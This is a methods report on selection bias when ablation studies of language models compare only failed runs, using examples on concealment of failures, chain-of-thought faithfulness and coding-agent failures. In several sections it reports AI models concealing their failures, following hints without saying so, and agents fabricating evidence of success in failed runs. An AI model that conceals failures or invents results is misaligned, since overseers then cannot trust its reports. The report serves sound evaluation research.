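# Selection bias from conditioning on failures in ablation studies of language models

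## What an ablation study compares, and how looking only at failures misleads

An ablation study changes one part of a system, usually by removing it, and compares how the system behaves with and without the change. Language model researchers use ablations to learn what a part does, for example by deleting a line from a prompt, leaving out a stage of training or switching off a component inside the network. In a behavioural ablation, the researcher compares what the model does, such as whether it finishes a task or admits a mistake.

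*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) examines why AI agents (models that carry out a task over several steps) go wrong. In 45 to 67% of episodes across three models, the agent asked a reasonable question, got the answer and then asked again instead of acting. When the researchers let the agent see its own earlier question at the second step, and changed nothing else, the repeated asking fell to zero on both models they tested. The problem was in the software around the model, so editing the model would have been the wrong fix. Other ablations compare two wordings of an instruction. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), researchers gave coding agents reports of bugs that somebody had already fixed, so the right move was to leave the code alone. Agents did so 80.5% of the time under a prompt that offered the choice to abstain or fix, and 65.5% of the time under a prompt built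 around reproducing the bug.

In this report, an item is one task, question or scenario. A run is one response, or one sequence of actions, that the model produces on an item. An arm is one condition of the experiment. The control arm keeps the original setup, and the intervention arm applies the ablation.

The comparison can support a causal claim because the experimenter decides which arm each run belongs to. In a medical trial, the experimenter assigns patients at random. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) explain in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* that random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in traits that nobody measured. Language models allow a stronger comparison because the experimenter can run every item in both arms. With either method, if the arms differ over all items by more than chance would explain, the intervention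 caused the difference.

Statisticians put this in terms of potential outcomes. Each unit has two: Y(0), what would happen to it in the control arm, and Y(1), what would happen to the same unit under the intervention. Ding and Li (2017), in *Causal Inference*, define a causal effect as a comparison of potential outcomes "for the same set of units". That last phrase carries most of the weight in what follows. (Models usually sample their outputs at random, which makes "the same unit" harder to pin down. The example below supposes that each task has one fixed result in each arm.)

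Many questions about language models concern only some of the runs, such as whether a model conceals its failures. A model can conceal a failure only in a run that fails, so a researcher would naturally take the failed runs from each arm and compare the share in which the model conceals the failure. This is a conditional comparison, where failing is the selecting event, S, and concealment is the feature, Y. The researcher could instead compute a joint rate in each arm, the share of all runs in which the model both fails and conceals the failure.

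The conditional comparison can mislead because failure is a post-treatment variable, meaning that it comes after the intervention and can be changed by it. Splitting the data by task length is safe because length is fixed before the prompt is changed, but splitting by failure is not. Trained experimenters often make the equivalent mistake. Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 experimental articles in three leading political science journals and found that 46.7% dropped cases based on, or statistically controlled for, something the treatment could have affected.

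### A thousand tasks

Take 1,000 tasks, and let the intervention be the removal of a confusing line from the prompt. The tasks fall into three groups.

| Number of tasks | Fail in control | Fail under intervention | Share of failures concealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | yes | yes | 80% |
| 300 | yes | no | 20% |
| 500 | no | no | no failures |

In the control arm, 500 tasks fail and the model conceals 220 of those failures (44%), 160 from the first group and 60 from the second. Under the intervention, only the first group still fails, and the model conceals 160 of those 200 failures (80%). A researcher who looks only at failures will report that removing the line made the model nearly twice as likely to conceal them.

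Yet on each of the 200 tasks that still fail, the model does exactly what it did before. The only change is that 300 failures, most of them openly admitted, have become successes. Over all 1,000 tasks, concealed failures fall from 22% to 16%. A company that put the line back because of the 80% figure would get 300 more failures, 60 of them concealed.

In symbols, the researcher has computed

E[Y(1) | S(1) = 1] − E[Y(0) | S(0) = 1],

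where S(0) and S(1) record whether a task fails in each arm. The first term averages over 200 tasks and the second over 500. They are not the same set of units, so the difference is not a causal effect by Ding and Li's definition, however carefully the experimenter assigned the arms.

The error can also go downwards. If the model instead hides 20% of the stubborn failures and 80% of the fixable ones, the concealment rate among failures falls from 56% to 20%. The intervention then appears to make the model more honest, even though none of the remaining failures has changed. Selection can also mask a real effect. With the original rates, if the intervention does make the model more honest on the 200 stubborn tasks, cutting concealment there from 80% to 44%, the rate among failures is 44% in both arms and the researcher reports no effect.

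Medical statisticians have long known this pattern. Joffe, Small and Hsu (2007), in *Defining and Estimating Intervention Effects for Groups*, give almost the same example, using invented numbers for patients with weak kidneys. Aggressive treatment of high blood pressure prevents kidney failure in some of them and has no effect on anyone's risk of a heart attack. Half the patients never reach kidney failure, 30% reach it only if untreated, and 20% reach it either way; their heart attack risks are 10%, 20% and 30%, respectively. Among patients who reach kidney failure, the heart attack rate is 30% with treatment and 24% without. Among those who do not, it is 13.75% with treatment and 10% without. The treatment looks harmful in both subsets, although the rate over all patients is 17% with or without treatment.

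The pattern also appears in data from a real language model. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, trained a model in stages and tested it on 8,139 questions about social groups. The text supplied with each question did not contain enough information to answer it, so the right response was to say that the answer is unknown. Here the selecting event is giving an answer at all, and the feature is choosing the stereotyped option. After a stage of safety training, the model answered far fewer of the questions, and stereotyped answers fell from 17.2% to 6.7% of all scored questions. But the stereotyped share of the answers it did give rose from 86.2% to 93.0%, so looking only at those answers would make it seem that safety training had made the model more prejudiced.

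Han's counts show that the rise came from counter-stereotyped answers disappearing faster than stereotyped ones. Of the 1,397 questions with a stereotyped answer before safety training, 38% still got a usable answer afterwards, compared with 17% of the 223 with a counter-stereotyped answer. Of the 535 stereotyped answers after safety training, 517 were on questions that had a stereotyped answer before it, and only 11 were on questions the model had previously declined. Han reports the conditional shares for completeness but chooses not to use them as evidence about the model's preferences.

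In an experiment on election officials, selection instead made a difference look smaller. The officials received emails asking how to vote, signed with either a Latino or a non-Latino White name. They answered 64.8% of the emails with Latino names and 70.5% of the others. The original researchers also compared how friendly the replies were, which left out officials who didn't reply. *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments* (Coppock, 2018) reanalysed the data. Among replies, friendliness was 3.5 points lower for Latino names, a gap that chance could explain. When unanswered emails were counted as not friendly, the gap was 6.1 points, too large to be easily explained by chance. The two figures measure different things, but only the second compares all the officials in each group.

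### The same bias as a causal graph

A causal graph draws an arrow from each cause to its effect. For the thousand tasks it looks like this:

```
intervention  →  failure  ←  difficulty  →  concealment
```

The intervention has no arrow to concealment, because in the example it never changes how the model handles a given failure. Difficulty has arrows to both failure and concealment, because the model fails harder tasks more often and is more likely to hide those failures.

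Both the arm and task difficulty affect failure, which makes failure a collider, and selecting on a collider creates an association between its causes. Over all 1,000 tasks, the arm is unrelated to difficulty because both arms contain the same tasks. If we call the 200 stubborn tasks hard and the 300 fixable ones moderate, hard tasks account for 40% of failures in the control arm and all failures under the intervention. Since hard tasks bring more concealment, the intervention appears to be associated with concealment among failures.

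Montgomery and colleagues turn this into a formula for a simple linear model. Let U be the hidden common cause. Then

conditional difference = true effect + (influence of U on Y) × (mean of U among selected intervention units − mean of U among selected control units).

In the example, U is 1 for a hard task and 0 for a moderate one. The true effect is zero, U raises concealment by 60 points, and the two means of U are 1 and 0.4. The formula gives a bias of 60 × 0.6 = 36 points, which equals the jump from 44% to 80%. This bias doesn't depend on the number of tasks, so a larger study would give the same wrong answer with a narrower margin of error. The simple form of the formula assumes that the effect and the influence of U are the same for every unit. When they vary, the bias remains but is harder to write down.

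The same researchers ran a survey experiment that shows this imbalance. About 1,200 people read a short biography of a Colorado judge, which for some of them mentioned that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. Across all respondents, this mention lowered support for keeping the judge by 0.21 on a four-point scale. The researchers then deliberately made the mistake of splitting people by how close they felt to the judge's politics, which they had asked about after the biography. The mention now seemed to raise support by 0.26 among those who felt close to her and to lower it by 0.46 among the rest. It had made the judge look more conservative, so the people who still felt close to her were more conservative themselves, averaging 4.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.7 for those who felt close to her in the control group.

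The common cause differs from field to field. Gonçalves, Yamamoto and Suzuki (2026), in *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework*, use age, which affects both whether patients survive and how well they live if they do. For language models, difficulty is the obvious candidate. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) treats difficulty as the common cause in tests of whether a model's written reasoning drives its answer. These tests often keep only the tasks the model got right, and difficulty affects both whether the model gets a task right and whether its answer changes as it should when a researcher alters the reasoning. Adjusting for measured difficulty helps only as far as the measure captures everything that matters. Any other shared cause, such as an ambiguous specification or a weak test suite, causes the same bias if nobody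 records it.

### When the comparison is harmless

Comparing only the failures gives a sound answer in two situations.

Comparing only failures can be valid when the same tasks fail with and without the intervention, that is, when S(1) = S(0) for every task. Both averages then cover the same tasks, so their difference is an ordinary subgroup effect. Ding's *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives this as the exception to the general rule against conditioning on a post-treatment variable.

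Equal failure rates do not show that the two arms fail on the same tasks. If the intervention fixed the 300 moderate tasks but broke 300 tasks that never used to fail, both arms would have a failure rate of 50%, but three in five of the failures in each arm would be on tasks that the other arm passed. The same problem could arise with the coding agents, which realised that the bug was already gone at nearly the same rate under the two prompts, 81.0% and 79.5%. Anyone comparing abstention only among runs where the agent realised this would still have to show that these runs were on the same tasks under both prompts.

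The comparison is also valid if the feature is unrelated to whatever decides which units fail. Suppose the model concealed half of its failures on hard and moderate tasks alike. The control arm would show 250 concealed failures out of 500 and the intervention arm 100 out of 200, both 50%. The failing tasks would differ between the arms, but the difference would not affect the rate of concealment. A weaker condition can also be enough. According to Jiang, Yang and Ding (2022), conditioning on the observed value of an intermediate variable has a valid causal interpretation when that variable is "essentially randomized" given the treatment and the measured covariates. For the thousand tasks, this would mean that chance determines which tasks of equal measured difficulty fail in each arm.

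This condition is closely related to what statisticians call principal ignorability, named after the principal strata, which are the groups of units defined by S(0) and S(1) together. When each unit appears in only one arm, researchers cannot test the condition from the data, so any argument for it has to rely on knowledge of the tasks. That argument looks weak for concealment. A failure that disappears when someone deletes a confusing line was probably a slip or a misreading, while one that remains is more likely to come from a task the model cannot do, and a model probably would not report the two equally candidly.

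## How to recognise the problem in a published study

Published studies mostly report percentages, so an audit starts by finding out what each one is a percentage of. There are four steps:

1. Find the denominator of each rate, which is the set of runs that the researchers divided by.
2. Ask whether the intervention could change which runs are in that set.
3. Compare how often the selecting event happens in each arm.
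4. Measure how many of the selected items are the same in both arms.

The study's claim also matters. "Among the runs that failed under this prompt, the model hid 80% of the failures" describes one arm, and it is true regardless of what caused the failures. The bias appears when researchers subtract another arm's figure from this one and attribute the difference to the prompt.

Each analysis in a paper needs its own check, because researchers often calculate different results over different sets of examples. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* reviews 18 papers on whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer. One team looked for shortcuts only in correct solutions to Putnam competition problems, but used all its question pairs in a separate analysis.

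Sometimes the restriction is unnecessary. A successful run has no failure to conceal, but researchers can measure many other features in every run. In the same paper, they gave models arithmetic problems, then changed one intermediate value in each and checked whether the model reached the new correct answer. The model GLM-5.3 did so on 507 of 1,000 problems (50.7%). Among the 515 problems it had originally answered correctly, it did so on 299 (58.1%). A gap of this kind always equals

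share among correct answers − share among all answers = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1),

where C is 1 if the original answer was right and A is 1 if the model handled the change. The gap vanishes only when the two are uncorrelated, and its size differs from model to model. For GLM-5.2, in a much smaller test of 100 problems, the two shares were 44.0% and 45.6%. The difference between the two models is therefore 6.7 points over all problems and 12.5 points over the ones each answered correctly.

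### Measuring the overlap

The Jaccard index measures how far two sets overlap:

J = (items selected in both arms) / (items selected in at least one arm).

J is 1 when the two arms' sets of failed tasks are identical and 0 when they have no tasks in common. In the thousand-task example, 200 tasks fail in both arms and 500 fail in at least one, so J is 200/500, or 0.4.

Equal failure rates do not guarantee a high J, because the failures can come from different tasks. For example, if the model fails tasks A and B out of four in the control arm, and C and D under the intervention, both failure rates are 50% but J is 0.

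Many papers give only the two rates, but these still set limits. J can be no larger than the smaller rate divided by the larger. If the rates add up to less than 100%, it can be as low as zero. A paper that also gives the share of items with different outcomes in the two arms, d, provides enough to calculate J exactly. With failure rates f₀ and f₁,

J = (f₀ + f₁ − d) / (f₀ + f₁ + d).

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) provides the numbers for such a calculation. It compares 19 coding agents on 500 real bug reports from open-source projects. Two of the agents used the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, inside different software frameworks. They solved 79.2% and 78.3% of the tasks and had the same outcome on 93%, but most of that agreement comes from tasks that both solved. At least one agent failed on roughly 124 tasks, and on about 35 of those the other succeeded, so J for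 the failures is about 0.72. Chance probably explains some of these differences, since each agent had only one run per task. Running the control arm twice would show how much overlap to expect when nothing has changed.

When both arms select the same number of items, differences in which items they select can change a conditional rate by at most (1 − J)/(1 + J), or about 16 points when J is 0.72. If these two agents differed by 10 points in how often they concealed failures, the choice of framework might have had no effect on concealment. A 40-point difference would be too large for selection alone to explain.

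### Reasoning that leaves out a hint

Many tests of faithful reasoning score only the answers that a hint has changed. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) used this design in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, and several later studies follow it. Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint towards a particular answer. They used six kinds of hint, including an expert's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given before and an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. They scored a response only if the model switched to the hinted answer, and counted it as faithful if the reasoning acknowledged the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gives the resulting faithfulness rates as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

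Here the selecting event is switching to the hinted answer, and the feature is acknowledging the hint. (This amounts to filtering items by the hint's estimated effect, which causes a separate problem when answers vary from run to run.) The score for one model accurately describes that model's switched answers. But Chen and colleagues also concluded that reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for correct answers, brought only modest gains in faithfulness that soon levelled off. That is a causal claim about training, and conditioning on switched answers can bias it because training may also change which hints the model follows.

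Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are publicly available, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. For each question, all the hints pointed to the same wrong answer. MiniMax-M2.5 switched to that answer in 20.2% of hinted runs, the lowest rate, and Qwen3.5-27B did so in 44.6%, the highest, so J for those two models is at most 0.45. Faithfulness scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

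Young concludes that faithfulness varies with a model's architecture and training and with the kind of hint. This accurately describes the scores, but it does not show that a different training method would make a given model more candid, because the models differ in many ways at once and each was scored on a different set of questions, those where it followed the hint. Seed-1.6-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B each followed a hint without saying so in roughly 14% of all hinted runs. Qwen still scored 68.3% to Seed's 39.7%, because it followed hints twice as often.

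The comparison between kinds of hint comes closer to a true ablation, because the same models answered the same questions and only the hint changed. Each hint had 5,976 runs, and the rates over all runs below follow from Young's counts. (Young leaves out the sixth hint, which reorders the options, because it changed so few answers.)

| Hint | Model followed it (share of all runs) | Acknowledged, among runs that followed it | Followed silently (share of all runs) |
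|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 10.9% | 35.5% | 7.0% |
| A professor's opinion | 34.0% | 53.9% | 15.7% |
| Answer key in the metadata | 25.6% | 69.9% | 7.7% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 47.3% | 77.7% | 10.6% |
| Answer key obtained without permission | 54.1% | 79.4% | 11.1% |

Young takes the acknowledgement rates to mean that models are least open about social pressure and most open about breaking rules. But the models followed the stolen answer key five times as often as the supposed earlier answer, so J for those two hints cannot exceed 0.20. The few answers that changed under the weaker hint may come mostly from questions the model was already unsure about, where a hint would need less discussion. Over all runs, the models silently followed the stolen key more often than the supposed earlier answer, even though the stolen key has the best faithfulness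 score in the table.

The same difficulty affects Young's attempt to reproduce the DeepSeek-R1 result. Young got 74.8% instead of 39%, and suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a more lenient judge may explain the gap. More explicit hints could also have changed which answers switched, so some of the 36-point difference may come from selection.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a companion paper, makes a claim that passes the audit. The claim covers 10,506 runs in which the model chose the hinted wrong answer. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the model's private reasoning but not in its visible answer, and the reverse happened in 0.5%. Both texts come from the same runs, so the two percentages have the same denominator. The paper's comparisons between models are weaker, because each model's rate is calculated only from the runs in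 which that model chose the hinted wrong answer. Words related to the hint appeared only in the reasoning in 88.3% of 1,018 such runs for a 32-billion-parameter model, and in 58.9% of 609 for a related 7-billion-parameter model. Young rightly treats this pair as too little evidence about the effect of size.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, make a more openly causal claim. They set out to test whether the techniques that produce reasoning models, which learn to work through problems at length, increase faithfulness. When a professor's opinion changed the model's answer, DeepSeek-R1 described that influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a model built on the same base. R1 changed its answer on 18.7% of questions and V3 on 15.3%. Chua and Evans see no general difference in these rates between reasoning and non-reasoning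 models, but they do not report how many questions had changed answers from both R1 and V3.

If we treat both rates as shares of the same questions, R1 described the influence on about 11.1% of all questions and V3 on about 1.0%. With no overlap between the questions on which the two models switched, selection could explain the whole difference. A modest overlap, with J above roughly 0.34, would mean that R1 was more open on the shared questions, even if it described the influence on every question where it alone switched. The conclusion is probably right, and a list of the switched questions would settle it.

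For other hints, the switching rates differ widely. When the researchers put a wrong answer into the model's own earlier reply, Gemini's reasoning model switched on 2.2% of questions and its ordinary counterpart on 30.1%. Adding a harmless phrase to the prompt changed 1.4% of the reasoning model's answers, so some of its switches after the hint may have happened by chance. If so, the hint didn't influence those answers, and the model shouldn't be expected to mention it as a reason.

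*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that leaving out a hint does not prove that a model's reasoning is unfaithful. The paper applied other tests of faithfulness to reasoning that failed to mention a hint. For some models, more than half of the cases counted as faithful under these tests. One test worked only when the model gave the same answer with and without written reasoning, which left no cases for one combination of model, task and hint. This selection would invalidate a comparison between models, but the paper's claim requires only that some reasoning omits the hint and is still faithful.

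A measure with a fixed denominator can still be a poor one. An older test counts how often a model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning, and treats agreement as a sign that the reasoning was unnecessary. Selection cannot affect this test, because it counts every question. But when Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, corrected it for models' habit of favouring certain answer letters, accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the scores.

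### Accuracy among attempted questions

Accuracy has the same problem when a model can decline to answer. Suppose a model attempts all 100 questions in the control arm and gets 60 right. A new prompt tells it to answer only when confident, and it now attempts 50 and gets 40 right. Accuracy among attempted questions rises from 60% to 80%, but the model may have already got those 40 right in the control arm. In that case, the prompt removed 30 wrong answers and 20 right ones, and corrected none.

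The 80% still describes the answers a user will see under the new prompt, but it isn't evidence that the prompt made the model better at the questions. The Korean bias test has the same structure, except that it measures stereotyping instead of accuracy.

A study can also exclude responses from the denominator by accident. In *Lie to Me*, Young calculated accuracy only over responses from which a program could extract an answer, which excluded between 0 and 58 of the 498 questions, depending on the model. For a model with 58 exclusions, a score of 80% would become 70.7% if the missing answers counted as wrong. Young states this condition and uses accuracy only as a rough guide to capability, so the descriptive claim is sound. The ranking of models with close scores is less reliable, such as the three that scored 71.8%, 72.4% and 72.5%.

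An easy safeguard is to report the result twice, once counting responses with no usable answer as failures and once leaving them out. In the arithmetic study, 87 of 1,600 responses had no usable answer. The researchers first counted these as failures to handle the changed problem. When they left them out, the gap between correct answers and all answers shrank for each of the four models but stayed positive.

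### Shares of failure types

Researchers often sort failed runs by cause and report each cause's share. These shares add up to 100%, so fixing one kind of failure raises the share of every other kind. Suppose 30 runs fail because the agent misused information it had, and 30 because it lacked knowledge. A change that fixes 20 of the second kind raises the share of misused information from 50% to 75%, although the same 30 runs still fail for the same reason.

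Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, classified 1,184 failed runs by command-line coding agents. They tested seven models in three frameworks, making 21 systems, on 89 tasks. In 57.9% of the failures, the decisive mistake was "epistemic", their term for ignoring, forgetting or misreading available information. This was the largest category in all 21 systems, with shares from 44% to 80%. That claim describes each system separately, so differences in which runs failed do not undermine it.

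Comparing the shares across systems is riskier, because pass rates ranged from 19% to 45%. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 19% of tasks in one framework, MiniSWE, and 40% in another, Terminus2. Epistemic failures fell from about 46% of all runs in MiniSWE to 35% in Terminus2, but their share of failures was almost identical, at 57% and 58%. That share alone could suggest that the framework made no difference to this kind of mistake. The failure rates put J between 0.41 and 0.74, so at least about a quarter of the tasks that Gemini failed in either framework were failed in only one.

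Zhao and colleagues also infer that reducing the misuse of information would probably improve agents whatever their model or framework. The shares give this causal prediction only weak support, because an agent that avoids one mistake may still fail through another. They also cover only the decisive errors in failed runs, although the researchers found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. The shares therefore cannot show whether misusing information is more likely than missing knowledge to turn a run into a failure.

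### What failed runs look like

Other studies compare failed runs with successful ones. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar et al., 2025) reports that failed runs were longer on average for all three coding agents examined, by 12.6% to 82.5%. This difference does not by itself show that long runs cause failure, or that agents should stop sooner.

Mehtiyev and Assunção revisited this with 9,374 runs. Within each of the 19 agents, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14.0% to 111.9%. They then compared runs on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not. Here successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps compared with 39.6 for failed runs, and they were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks.

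A small invented example shows how both results can be true even if length has no effect on success.

| | Easy task | Medium task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agent | 30 steps, succeeds | 45 steps, succeeds | 60 steps, fails |
| Weak agent | 20 steps, succeeds | 35 steps, fails | 50 steps, fails |

Each agent's failures are longer than its successes, because harder tasks take more steps. On the medium task, the only one where the agents' outcomes differ, the success is longer because the strong agent takes more steps on every task. Holding the task fixed removes the effect of difficulty but leaves differences between agents, as Mehtiyev and Assunção acknowledge. Neither comparison shows what would happen if the same agent took more steps on the same task.

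The paper's main claim, that the direction depends on what the researcher holds fixed, is descriptive and sound. The paper also advises against using length alone to detect failures. This seems too strong for someone monitoring a single agent, who usually doesn't know how hard each task is. The relevant comparison for that person is within one agent, and it had the same direction all 19 times. A long run can be a useful warning even if its length didn't cause the failure.

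Advice drawn from successful runs needs similar care. Zhao and colleagues found that successful recoveries from an error took a median of 5 steps, while failed attempts took 12, and they suggest capping the effort an agent spends on recovery. But errors that take 5 steps to fix are probably easier than those an agent never fixes. A cap would save computing time on hopeless runs but also cut off some slow recoveries that would have worked, and the medians do not show how many.

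Zhao and colleagues also found that agents fabricated evidence of success in 26% of failed runs. In 84% of those cases, the fabrication began at or after the point where the run became unrecoverable, and they conclude that fabrication is a response to failure and not a cause of it. The 26% figure accurately describes the failed runs, but the causal conclusion is doubtful because annotators identified the unrecoverable point in hindsight, as the step after which the agent never recovered. If an agent gave up on a repair that might have worked and started inventing results, the annotators would mark the run as unrecoverable from about that step.

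## Choosing which effect to estimate

When an ablation changes how often a model fails, the question "does the ablation affect concealment?" has at least four meanings. The same ablation can have a large effect under one meaning and none under another.

| Causal question | Name of the effect | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| How many concealed failures does the change add or remove? | Effect on the joint rate | Whether to ship the change |
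| On tasks that fail with or without the change, does the model conceal more? | Survivor effect | Whether to credit or blame the change for the model's candour |
| If every task failed, would the change make the model conceal more? | Effect with the selecting event set by the experimenter | Whether to trust the model's reports when it fails on unfamiliar tasks |
| Which part of the change affects concealment? | Conditional separable effect | Which part of the change to keep |

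### The effect on the joint rate

Someone deciding whether to ship a change mostly wants to know how many concealed failures users will meet. If Y is 1 for a concealed failure and 0 for an admitted one, the effect is

E[S(1)Y(1)] − E[S(0)Y(0)].

A successful run counts as 0, so every item has a value in both arms. As in any experiment, the comparison requires only that items be randomly assigned to arms or that every item be run in both.

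The joint rate is the product of two numbers that papers often report separately. Let A be the selection rate (here, the share of runs that fail) and L the conditional share (the share of failures that the model conceals), with subscript 0 for control and 1 for the intervention. The joint rate is A × L, and adding and subtracting A₁L₀ gives an exact identity:

change in joint rate = L₀ × (A₁ − A₀) + A₁ × (L₁ − L₀).

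In the thousand-task example, failures fall from 50% to 20% of tasks and the concealed share rises from 44% to 80%, so

0.44 × (−30) + 0.20 × 36 = −13.2 + 7.2 = −6.0 points.

The second term, 7.2 points, comes from which failures disappeared, not from the model becoming less candid. The model handles every remaining failure exactly as before. If the 300 repaired failures had been typical of the control arm, the model would have concealed 44% of them, and repairing them would have removed 132 concealed failures. The model had concealed only 20% of them, so repairing them removed 60, and the difference of 72 tasks accounts for the 7.2 points.

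The split also depends on an arbitrary choice of which product to add and subtract. Using A₀L₁ instead gives −24.0 + 18.0, which has the same total but a second term more than twice as large.

Han applies the identity to 17 comparisons between the original Korean model and its retrained versions. The first term ranged from −13.42 to +1.47 points, and the second from 0.00 to 0.45. Han concludes that users would see more or fewer stereotyped answers mainly because the model answered more or fewer questions, but does not conclude that its underlying preferences stayed the same. That caution is right, because after safety training the model answered only 7.2% of the questions, and 86.2% of the original model's answers were already stereotyped. Even if every answer the retrained model still gave had been stereotyped, the second term would have been only about 1 point.

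Counting a success as 0 is natural when measuring concealed failures, because a successful run contains none. It is harder to justify for a rating from 1 to 10 of how clearly the model explains what went wrong. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, raises this problem for trials that measure patients' quality of life. Scoring a dead patient as 0 requires a judgement about how a poor life compares with death, and patients may disagree. The resulting average depends on this judgement as well as on the drug's effects.

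### The survivor effect

In 2002, Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed sorting units by what would happen to them in both arms. The pair S(0), S(1) has four possible values, and each defines a principal stratum. The table shows how many of the thousand tasks and of Han's 8,139 questions fall in each stratum. For Han's questions, the selecting event is a usable answer, and the two arms are the model before and after safety training. The medical names come from *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials*.

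| Principal stratum | S(0) | S(1) | Medical name | Thousand tasks | Han's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always selected | 1 | 1 | Always-survivors | 200 | 564 |
| Selected only in control | 1 | 0 | Harmed | 300 | 1,056 |
| Selected only under intervention | 0 | 1 | Protected | 0 | 11 |
| Never selected | 0 | 0 | Never-survivors | 500 | 6,508 |

Whether a task fails can depend on which arm the experimenter runs, but its pair of potential outcomes, one for each arm, does not. A stubborn task, for example, is one that would fail in both arms, and the choice of arm only determines which of those failures the experimenter sees. The stratum, which is defined by this pair, therefore works like a baseline characteristic, and splitting the data by it would be as safe as splitting by task length. However, an experimenter who runs each task in only one arm never sees the whole pair.

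The survivor effect is the effect within the always-selected stratum:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S(0) = S(1) = 1].

The effect on tasks that the model fails in both arms is what medical statisticians call the survivor average causal effect (SACE). It is zero for the thousand tasks, because the model conceals 80% of these failures in each arm.

The medical vocabulary comes from trials in which the feature exists only for living patients, so "surviving" means having a feature to measure. Concealment can be measured only when a task fails, so a failed task counts as a survivor. A task that the intervention repairs therefore belongs to the "harmed" stratum, although nothing bad happened to it. Anyone using a formula or software package from medicine should code failure as survival.

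In Rubin's hypothetical drug trial, the survivor effect and the conditional comparison have opposite signs. The drug raises survival from 40% to 60%. One patient in five would live with or without it, and the drug raises their quality-of-life score from 700 to 900. Yet survivors average 700 with the drug and 750 without it. The treated survivors include a large group whom the drug kept alive in poor health, averaging 600. The untreated survivors include some fairly healthy people, averaging 800, whom the drug would have killed. Comparing survivors therefore makes the drug look harmful to quality of life, although it helps all the patients who would live either way, the only ones for whom the comparison makes sense.

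Han's counts allow the same calculation on real data. The model answered 564 questions both before and after safety training. Its answers to 527 of them were stereotyped before training (93.4%), and 524 were afterwards (92.9%). The survivor effect is a drop of half a percentage point, but the stereotyped share of all answers rose by almost seven points. The apparent increase in prejudice came entirely from the change in which questions the model answered.

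The survivor effect suits a researcher who wants to know whether a change altered the model's behaviour on failures that would have happened anyway. A company cannot use it to estimate how many concealed failures to expect, because it excludes the 300 tasks that the change repaired.

### Setting the selecting event

A researcher can also ask what would happen if every run failed. The effect is

E[Y(1, s = 1) − Y(0, s = 1)],

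where s = 1 means that the experimenter makes the selecting event happen. Statisticians call this a controlled direct effect. Stensrud, Robins and colleagues (2020), in *Conditional Separable Effects*, doubt its value in medicine. It would describe a cancer drug's effect on quality of life in a world where nobody died, or a vaccine's effect on the amount of virus in the blood if researchers infected everyone.

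Researchers can run the experiment on a language model by giving it a broken tool or a half-finished attempt that has already gone wrong, and then reading its report. Every task can then contribute to the comparison, including the 500 that never fail on their own.

Estimating this effect requires staged failures that resemble natural ones. A model may readily report a broken tool but not its own mistake, in which case a test with broken tools would overstate its candor. The average also gives full weight to easy tasks, which users would rarely see fail. An instruction to admit failure might work well on those tasks and do nothing on tasks the model fails with or without it. The staged test would then show a benefit even though the survivor effect was zero.

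### Splitting the intervention into parts

Many interventions change several things at once. Suppose a company revises its prompt by deleting the confusing line and adding an instruction to report any failure. Suppose also that the added instruction halves concealment on every kind of failure and never changes which tasks fail. Testing the two edits separately takes four arms.

| | Without the reporting line | With the reporting line |
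|---|---|---|
| Confusing line kept | 220 of 500 failures concealed (44%) | 110 of 500 (22%) |
| Confusing line deleted | 160 of 200 (80%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |

Within each row, the same tasks fail in both columns, so the difference between the columns is a causal effect of the reporting line. The line cuts concealment by 22 percentage points on the 500 tasks that fail with the confusing line in place, and by 40 points on the 200 that fail without it. But a researcher who compares only the old prompt with the new one sees concealment among failures fall from 44% to 40%, and may conclude that the revision barely affected candour.

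These are conditional separable effects. Let t be the version of the part that affects whether tasks fail, and r the version of the part that affects how the model reports failure. The effect is

E[Y(r = 1, t) − Y(r = 0, t) | S(t) = 1].

The notation S(t) is valid only if the reporting part does not affect the selecting event, directly or indirectly. Stensrud and colleagues call this main condition isolation. If it holds, the researcher can observe the group in question, which consists of the tasks that fail under version t. The condition could easily be false, because a model that expects to report its failures may check its work more carefully and fail less often.

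Stensrud and colleagues propose testing isolation by running all four arms and checking whether the selecting event is equally common with either version of the reporting part. Unequal rates refute isolation, but it can also be false when the rates are equal. A researcher who runs every item in all four arms can apply a stricter test by checking whether the same items fail with either version.

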